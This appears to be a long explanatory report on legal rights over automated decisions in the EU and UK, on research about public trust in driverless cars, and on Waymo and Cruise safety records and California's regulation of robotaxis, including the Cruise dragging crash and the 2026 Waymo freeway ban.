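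The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a company could avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. If a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score when deciding whether to sign a contract, the applicant can use her rights against the credit agency, even though someone at the bank formally refused her. In 2025, the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can also ask how a system used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate answer.

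The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents national governments, seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its final position in October 2026 and must still negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article remains law until they agree to change it.

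The EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and welfare. The rule may protect a job applicant, but it doesn't give her the right to request anything. Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that seriously affects her, she can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. However, Article 86 doesn't entitle her to have the decision changed, and it excludes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic.

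Most people will have to wait for these protections. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but that article depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply until the later dates, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet.

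Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring older systems into line. A private company that starts using a system before the relevant deadline does not have to comply unless the system's design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to install systems early and avoid significant design changes.

Britain, by contrast, has given organisations more freedom since 5 February 2026 to make significant decisions by computer alone. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists the safeguards: organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them object and challenge the result, and provide human intervention on request. The police and other law enforcement bodies can suspend these safeguards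 for limited reasons, such as national security, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

The British change means organisations need less justification for automating a decision, but people keep the right to challenge it. The change therefore matters more to people who don't know about a decision or don't have time to fight it.

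In the EU, if an official seriously considers an AI recommendation and then refuses someone's application, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act will eventually give her a right to an explanation, but not to an appeal. Any right to appeal would have to come from another law, such as national administrative law. People refused by a government usually have that right, but rejected job applicants often don't.

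### A human or a hearing?

Human decisions are not always better. When England replaced the model's lower grades with teachers' estimates, the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Many teachers had evidently been generous. People protested much less about those errors, probably because most favoured the students.

Involving a human in the first decision can also achieve little if that person tends to follow the machine's advice. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate, and a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

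*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 267 participants considered a fictional loan application. It tested the effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, participants also valued explanations and the chance to contest, but adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer. The job seekers, by contrast, valued human involvement more than an appeal. Both results can be right because a human made the final decision in the hiring experiment but only supervised in the loan experiment. Appeals in the hiring experiment also went to a human, so it did not test whether people would accept an appeal to a second machine.

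Appeals have the practical advantage of directing human attention to disputed cases. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 5,000 are wrong. A three-minute check of every decision would take 5,000 hours, and three minutes is too short to find many errors. If 4,000 people appealed instead, staff could spend 75 minutes on each appeal in the same total time.

But if only half of the people with wrong decisions appealed, 2,500 errors would remain even if they all won. Those who most need to appeal may not do so, because they are ill, don't speak the language well or assume that the computer must be right. In Robodebt, a severe case, individuals won their appeals while the department kept sending the same unlawful demands to others.

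A right to contest therefore requires more than an appeal form. The person must know the reasons for the decision in enough detail to spot a mistake, and the agency should not collect a disputed debt while she waits. When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency should also have to correct the other cases it affected. An audit could find such faults even if nobody complains. The job seekers valued audits least, perhaps because an audit doesn't help with one's own rejection, but audits may be the most helpful option for people who never appeal.

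On these terms, a right to contest would usually serve people better than a guarantee that a human made the first decision, but it would still require some human involvement. A computer can recheck whether it used the right income figure, but a parent who argues that repaying a whole year's benefit is too harsh for a small mistake needs a person with the authority to make an exception. The Dutch parents dealt with human officials and judges, but for years neither group would make exceptions.

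Appeals also work only for decisions that someone can reverse. A bank can reconsider a loan, but a cyclist can't appeal against how much room a robotaxi leaves her. Any say she has must come earlier, when someone decides whether and where the cars may drive.

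## How does distrust affect whether people use driverless vehicles?

Someone who distrusts robotaxis can usually take a bus or drive instead, so distrust could leave the cars empty even where governments allow them. But people sometimes use machines they distrust and avoid ones they trust. To predict who will ride, researchers have mostly adapted models developed to predict who would use office software.

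### From trust to intention

In the 1980s, Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model to explain why employees did or didn't use new computer programs. The model holds that people's willingness to use a technology depends on whether they think it is useful and easy to use. In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined it with seven other theories into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. They kept usefulness and ease of use under new names and added two factors: social influence (whether people who matter to the user think she should use the technology) and facilitating conditions (such as technical support).

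Neither model has a term for danger, because a word processor rarely hurts anyone. Researchers who study driverless cars have therefore added trust and perceived risk. Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues (2025), in *The central role of trust and perceived risk*, did this with a survey of 938 Hungarians, who rated statements about fully self-driving cars from 1 to 7. Two equations give the main results:

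Perceived risk = −0.78 × trust

Intention to use = 0.57 × usefulness + 0.26 × support + 0.10 × ease of use − 0.10 × perceived risk

Trust here means the belief that the cars will drive safely and effectively and serve the user's interests. Perceived risk is the belief that they may fail and cause harm, and support is the expectation that help will be available. Each term measures how far a person is from the average, in standard deviations. The equations leave out random variation, as well as social influence, which had no clear effect.

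If a person's trust rises by one standard deviation, her perceived risk falls by 0.78 standard deviations, which raises her intention to use the cars by about 0.08 (0.78 × 0.10). If her view of the cars' usefulness rises by one standard deviation, her intention rises by 0.57 directly and by another 0.07 because usefulness also increases trust. The total effect of usefulness is about eight times that of trust, which makes the "central role" in the paper's title look doubtful.

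Yet trust and intention had a correlation of 0.83, so people who trusted the cars were very likely to say they would use them. The two results differ because the model assumes that trust affects intention only by reducing perceived risk. Huang (2023) surveyed 232 people for *Psychological factors affecting potential users’ intention to use autonomous vehicles*, tested for a direct effect of trust on intention, and found one. Trust and usefulness were also hard to separate in the Hungarian answers, with a correlation of 0.82, and both may partly reflect a general opinion of driverless cars. In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker similarly tested whether trust, utility and social comfort form one "general acceptance factor" for shared vehicles.

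Participants in the Hungarian survey also seem to have worried more about driverless cars making errors than about the cars pursuing the wrong aim, a fear that most polls don't cover. On average, they agreed more that the cars would keep their best interests in mind (5.04) than that the cars would be robust and safe (4.41). This is only a hint, because half the participants were 21 or younger and the statement about interests was vague.

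### Intentions in a questionnaire

Reviews that combine many surveys find a larger role for trust. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) fitted a model to data from 36 studies and found that trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, with ease of use last. Trust came first in every subgroup, but perceived risk had a clear effect only in American samples, among middle-aged people and for fully automated cars. This may help explain why risk mattered so little to young Hungarians.

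In a newer analysis of 107 studies, *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025) also found that usefulness and trust mattered and that ease of use had only a weak effect, which makes sense because a robotaxi passenger has little to learn. They found that losing personal control was another important influence. The older models leave this out, probably because office software did not take over a task as personal as driving.

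*Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* pooled correlations from 35 articles. People who trusted the cars more were more willing to use them, but people who knew more about them were less willing. The second result suggests that companies may not win people over by teaching them about the technology. UC San Diego's survey suggested the opposite, but the studies may have measured different things, since people can hear a lot about driverless cars without learning their limits.

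Wiefel (2020), in *What Matters Most*, compared 51 articles by country, level of automation, ownership of the car and research method, and found that nearly all of these factors affected the results. It would therefore be unwise to use one coefficient from this literature to forecast demand in a particular city.

Most of these studies measure intention rather than use, which is their main weakness. Participants typically report their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire, and most have never ridden in a driverless car. An enthusiast may give high ratings throughout, which inflates the correlations between beliefs and intentions, and someone who already wants to ride may convince herself that the cars are safe. The Hungarian participants had to predict whether their next car would be autonomous, although no carmaker then sold a car that could drive itself everywhere.

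Research on AI in general also rarely takes place in real settings. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results comparing people's responses to AI and to humans, only 7 of which came from real settings. After adjusting for other differences between studies, it found lower acceptance when researchers measured intentions or choices than when they measured attitudes. Surveys of attitudes towards robotaxis may therefore overstate how many people will order one.

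### Who rides first

Surveys comparing riders with other people find large differences. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered driverless cars, 376 as passengers and the rest as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. JD Power (2024) and the Pew survey that Bishop reported compared riders with people across the United States.

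| Survey | Response | Riders | People who had not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, national, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in cities with robotaxis |
| Guirado and colleagues, Bay Area, 2026 | Trusted the cars to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |

The people most willing to ride are the first to do so, so we can't tell from these gaps how much riding changes people's minds. Suppose 200 of a city's 1,000 residents trust robotaxis, and riding in one changes nobody's opinion. If 80 of those 200 take a ride, along with 20 of the 800 who don't trust the cars, then 80% of riders trust robotaxis, compared with 13% of everyone else.

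The USC Schaeffer Center found that Los Angeles residents under 40 and graduates were more likely to have used a robotaxi, even after accounting for income. Both groups might have trusted the cars more before they ever rode in one.

The Bay Area survey provides somewhat better evidence that people learn from riding. Only 45% of passengers worried about the system malfunctioning, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. If riders were generally more optimistic, they should have worried less about both. But the pattern could also arise if the first people to ride already trusted machines more than they trusted other drivers.

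Guirado and colleagues also point out that 61% of their whole sample trusted the cars, compared with 13% nationally. Much of this difference arises because 46% of the sample had been passengers, compared with only about 5% of American adults. The 43–45% trust rate among non-passengers is a fairer comparison, but it is still high, perhaps because people get used to cars they see every day, or because the Bay Area attracts people who like new technology.

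Even if riding caused the whole 35-percentage-point gap in Pew's survey, it would have raised the national figure by less than two points so far, because only 5% of adults have ridden. This helps explain how riders can be enthusiastic while national confidence has stalled. CBT News reported that 58% of consumers in JD Power's 2026 index could recognise full automation, up from 43% in 2024, but that fewer than a quarter were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

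### After the first ride

Questioning the same people before and after a ride is a better way to measure its effect. In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 30 people in Guangzhou, China, on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi. The trip covered about 15 kilometres of city roads in 40 minutes. The riders' average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

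The participants also rated their willingness to use driverless taxis instead of ordinary ones, including at a lower or higher price. The men's ratings rose by 0.69, but the women's did not clearly change. If this result holds in larger groups, free first rides could widen the existing gap between men and women, even if both come to trust the cars more.

All participants were between 18 and 36, and the cars had no failures. Two experimenters rode with each person, which may have reassured them and encouraged polite answers. The study had no comparison group that took an ordinary taxi. A stronger test would offer free rides to people at random and later compare everyone offered a ride, including those who refused to get in, with everyone who wasn't.

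People who have already ridden rarely report losing trust. According to F&I Magazine, JD Power found in 2023 that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, 51% kept their high trust, and 2% lost trust. JD Power reported that the survey covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, some of whom had only seen a robotaxi. Riders also had to remember how much they had trusted the car before the ride, and later events often distort people's memories of their earlier opinions.

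Blind people may approach driverless cars differently from motorists, because they have less control to give up and more to gain from a car they could use alone. In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and partially sighted people described handing their safety to strangers as a normal part of getting around. One said that if passengers can't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless", but another said they would have to build up confidence in a driverless car.

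### Pedestrians who trust the car to stop

Pedestrians can learn to trust driverless cars without choosing to ride in them. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025), Chang, Yi and colleagues asked 33 people in China to cross a road without traffic lights as often as they safely could for 20 minutes. Commercial robotaxis used the road, and the researchers had another driverless car pass repeatedly. The cars always slowed or stopped when necessary, and the pedestrians' trust rose.

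Pedestrians who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, tended to trust driverless cars more, as did those who were less inclined to give way to vehicles. The researchers suggest that these pedestrians had more chances to see a car respond safely to their mistakes, while someone who waits for every car learns little about whether it would have stopped.

Pedestrians' trust in driverless cars could be dangerous. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a virtual-reality experiment with 30 people, participants who trusted the cars more also jaywalked more and kept less distance from them. They also looked less at oncoming cars, according to the University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*. The experiment found only correlations, though the article describes trust as the cause. Bold people might both trust the cars and take more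 risks. Whatever the cause, pedestrians who get used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may eventually do the same in front of a distracted human driver.

### Too little trust and too much

In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible, and that trust should be specific. For example, a driver might be right to rely on a system on a motorway but not at roadworks.

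Distrust can lead people to drive themselves when a driverless vehicle would be safer. For example, a commuter might average one serious crash every 2 million miles, and a robotaxi one every 10 million. If she drives because she thinks the robotaxi is more dangerous, she takes five times the risk.

Now suppose her own car has a Level 2 driver assistance system that fails to detect a stopped vehicle once every 5,000 miles on average. After 3,000 miles without a failure, she concludes that it always brakes and starts reading messages at the wheel. But a system with that failure rate has about a 55% chance of going 3,000 miles without a failure, so her experience is very weak evidence that it always brakes. She would be safer if she trusted the system less.

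A pleasant ride in a robotaxi is weak evidence of its safety for the same reason. A car that crashed every 10,000 kilometres would be far too dangerous for public roads, but would complete a 15-kilometre trip safely more than 99.8% of the time. The passengers in Guangzhou would probably have come to trust such a car about as much as they did the real one. Passengers can tell from a ride whether the car brakes smoothly and handles junctions well, but not how often it has serious crashes.

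*I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) surveyed 206 people and found that those who trusted an autonomous vehicle more would generally grant it more autonomy (a correlation of 0.58). Respondents' trust stayed fairly stable across situations, but the autonomy they would grant depended heavily on the situation. This is encouraging, because a driver who trusts a system too much can avoid some of the danger if she still takes over where it is likely to fail.

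Many owners of driver assistance systems seem to trust them too much. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, none of which could drive safely without supervision. The share of users who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The differences suggest that design and marketing may matter, though the three companies also attract different customers.

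### Getting used to it gradually

Some companies and researchers hope that driver assistance will prepare people for driverless cars. In June 2026, JD Power called lower-level automation "a critical pathway" to wider acceptance. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that 84% of drivers whose cars had lane-keeping or lane-departure features trusted them, compared with 50% of other drivers. The gaps for adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking were nearly as large. But some of these drivers had presumably chosen the features because they already trusted them, and trusting a lane-keeping system doesn't necessarily make someone willing to ride without a driver.

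Other results don't show that experience with driver assistance makes people more accepting of driverless vehicles. In the Guangzhou experiment, past use of driver assistance made no clear difference to trust. In *Key factors capturing the willingness to use automated vehicles for travel*, a survey of 2,105 people in China, those with experience of assisted driving were less willing to use automated vehicles. They may have seen the systems make mistakes and concluded that a car with nobody to correct it would be unsafe.

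That conclusion may be wrong, because a robotaxi uses different equipment and software from most Level 2 cars. But it could be worse for a person to learn from robotaxis that she can safely ignore the road, because she may then do the same in her own car, where she is still the driver. Gradual exposure can help people calibrate their trust only if they also learn how the systems differ.

### Would it work for a dangerous car?

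A company can increase trust by informing people or merely by reassuring them. If its method would raise trust just as much when the car was dangerous, the company is probably only reassuring them.

Giving a driverless car a human-like voice could increase people's trust in it without making it safer. In 2014, Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used an autonomous car, and others used an autonomous car that drove the same way but had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted the car with the name and voice most.

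Later research suggests that human-like design does not reliably raise trust. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* combined 66 articles with 5,903 participants and found almost no overall difference in trust between human-like and other designs (0.04 standard deviations). Human-like sound raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations, while human-like visual features lowered it by 0.48. Li and colleagues found that human-like design lowered acceptance of AI in general. A company that wants passengers to trust its robotaxi would do better to give it a human-like voice than a face, but neither is evidence that the vehicle is safe.

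In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Some of the 64 drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers liked hearing only the reason best. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also felt worse, so a company that chose the message drivers liked best would have given up some safety. The case for choosing the more comfortable message is stronger in a robotaxi, because the passenger doesn't drive.

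Explaining a system's limits should sometimes reduce trust. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) describes research in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when an automated car clearly showed what it couldn't do. General explanations of how AI works may have less effect. Li and colleagues found no clear effect on acceptance, though only 7 of the 287 results involved such explanations.

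Signals on the outside of a car can help pedestrians, but may also mislead them. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), pedestrians gave higher trust ratings to cars with one type of external display than to cars without any. One participant said the display seemed to be "looking out for my safety", while others called the idea misleading or deceptive. Some lost confidence when a car in the next lane didn't yield. It is useful for a pedestrian to know that one car has seen her, but dangerous if she takes the display to mean that the whole road is safe to cross.

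Published safety data come closest to passing the test, because an honest record would reveal a dangerous car, but people may not respond to them much. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) found that a car's performance affected trust more than what people had been told about its risk. Bigman and Gray likewise found that a computer's better success rate persuaded people mainly when they could see it next to a doctor's. A robotaxi app could therefore show the fleet's injury rate beside that of human drivers on the same streets, ideally with figures from an independent body.

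A single crash can affect people more than a long record of safe driving. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* describes a study in which news of a crash reduced trust, especially among people who had been positive about the technology. These people then stopped posting favourable messages on Twitter. Cars in a fleet share software, so it can be reasonable to lose trust in all of them after one crashes, but even a very safe fleet will have a few crashes.

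A stop button might make people more willing to ride by giving them some control. Losing control puts people off, and people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust it even slightly. But the button's value depends on what happens when a passenger presses it. If the car promptly finds a safe place to stop and lets her out, she can decide whether the trip continues. If the button only opens a call to a support agent, the company should tell her before she gets in, because she may be counting on it in an emergency.

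## How have cities responded to driverless taxis and their failures?

People who want to keep robotaxis off their streets have to persuade a government. In California that is usually the state, because state agencies license the cars rather than cities. Supporters and opponents both appeal to safety, and the evidence on it is now fairly good for Waymo and poor for every other company.

### 271 million miles

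By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

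The 95% figure comes from about 3 serious crashes, compared with an expected 58. Chance can change a count this small, so even if the human rate is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
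| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars do least well in rear-end crashes, probably because they can't do much about a driver who runs into them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal crash reports from all American operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind.

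Waymo's own researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

All these results depend on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the counties where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day. It also assumes that the police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

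Most of the variation between cities also comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo says it can't calculate how its safety compares with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Newer cars tend to be safer than old ones, but the age of the cars accounts for little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

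Empty cars are a bigger complication because they have no passengers to injure, and Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved one. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66% of the crashes involving human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less common. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but they can't explain most of the reduction.

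### An independent count

The best check on Waymo's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This test is subjective, but it addresses a real mismatch in reporting, because the companies had to report even trivial scrapes and human drivers often don't report serious crashes.

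Waymo's driverless cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

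The San Francisco result looks very different from Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in the city. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use most. If those streets are more dangerous than the suburbs, the IIHS method makes Waymo look worse than it is. I trust the direction of both results more than either percentage.

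IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its miles since the study period ended. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is therefore very weak evidence about the safety of a Tesla or Zoox robotaxi.

### Too few miles to count deaths

Human drivers in the United States have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo had covered by June. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time, by luck. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths and doesn't report them separately.

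In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven nearly that far, but not without deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes up to the end of 2024. Then, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the figures for human drivers also include deaths that a particular driver couldn't have prevented.

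Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, but a simulation can't include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

The serious-injury figures make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, because the same kinds of crash cause serious injuries and deaths. But the comparison covers only surface streets, and analysts have criticised the data for covering only city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crashes at freeway speeds could follow a different pattern.

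### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

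A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either, but most drivers would then have checked where the pedestrian was before moving the car.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said the staff had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired later concluded that the staff had tried to show the whole video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they never told the officials about the dragging.

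On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

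Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the one in Tempe were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two driverless programmes. Cruise's concealment probably did as much damage as the crash, because a regulator can't judge whether a company has fixed its software if it doesn't believe what the company tells it.

Regulators still depend heavily on companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang examined 512 crashes for which the company's form named a police agency. In at least 237, the written description never mentioned the police. Many of these omissions may be innocent, but someone who read only the description could think the crash was less serious than it was.

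### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Five months later, its cars started driving into roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency responsible for vehicle defects, lists 13 such cases.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that one rider thought they would die and that Waymo gave them three free rides.

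According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second possibility is closer to the fear that a machine will pursue the wrong aim, since a car can detect the cones and still treat something else as more important.

Waymo stopped freeway service and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns the whole fleet, it could send the cars new software without dealer visits. The remedy was still incomplete when NHTSA received the first version of the recall filing on 17 June. According to the 2 July version, freeway service began to return on 25 June, and every car that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June.

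Waymo issued two recalls within two months. For one of them, in May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road.

The June remedy did not end the problem on freeways. In the autumn, three Waymos entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In early November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while officers were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the agency saying the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

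Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in these incidents. It also paused freeway rides everywhere else. The pause affected Phoenix, Miami, Austin, Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on other streets continued.

The DMV banned Waymo from California freeways by changing the company's existing permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order also covers driverless testing, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that it planned to do so.

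The order has no fixed end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other difficult situations. On 17 November, the company said it was working with the state to bring the service back.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, had argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". That is good advice for surface streets, but the published comparisons leave out freeways, so Waymo had no comparable freeway record to answer the DMV's concerns.

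The DMV also had evidence beyond a video. The cars had repeated a known fault after Waymo said it had fixed it, and seven had made the mistake on the same day in May because they share software. The people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in the cars. A ban limited to freeways seems proportionate, since it stopped the dangerous part of the service and let the rest, which had a good record, continue.

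### San Francisco against the state

Robotaxi companies in California need permission from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities can object to these decisions but cannot veto them.

In August 2023, two months before the Cruise crash, the commission considered whether to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected strongly and wanted a slower expansion. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had recorded 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by driving into emergency scenes or blocking fire engines.

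The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed they could make the roads safer. The commissioner who voted against the expansion had wanted more information about the problems with emergency services before deciding. The next day, about ten Cruise cars stopped and blocked traffic in the North Beach neighbourhood. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

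San Francisco later sued the commission over its approval of Waymo's expansion. In 2024, a state senator proposed a law that would have let California cities regulate robotaxis themselves, but it didn't pass.

The city does have some power over property it owns. It runs San Francisco's airport, which didn't give Waymo a permit until September 2025. It also controls access to Market Street, a main road closed to private cars. A new mayor let Waymo's cars onto it in 2025. By then, the city was partly negotiating with the company rather than opposing it.

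Some residents want more say over driverless cars. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a nine-year-old cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, then proposed asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. The death of one cat is poor evidence about safety. Fielder's proposal addressed a separate complaint, that nobody had asked the neighbourhood whether it wanted the cars.

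In 2026, Newsweek described San Diego as cracking down on Waymo and asked whether other cities might follow. Californian cities have limited power to do so because they can't cancel a permit that the state has issued. Texas prevents its cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

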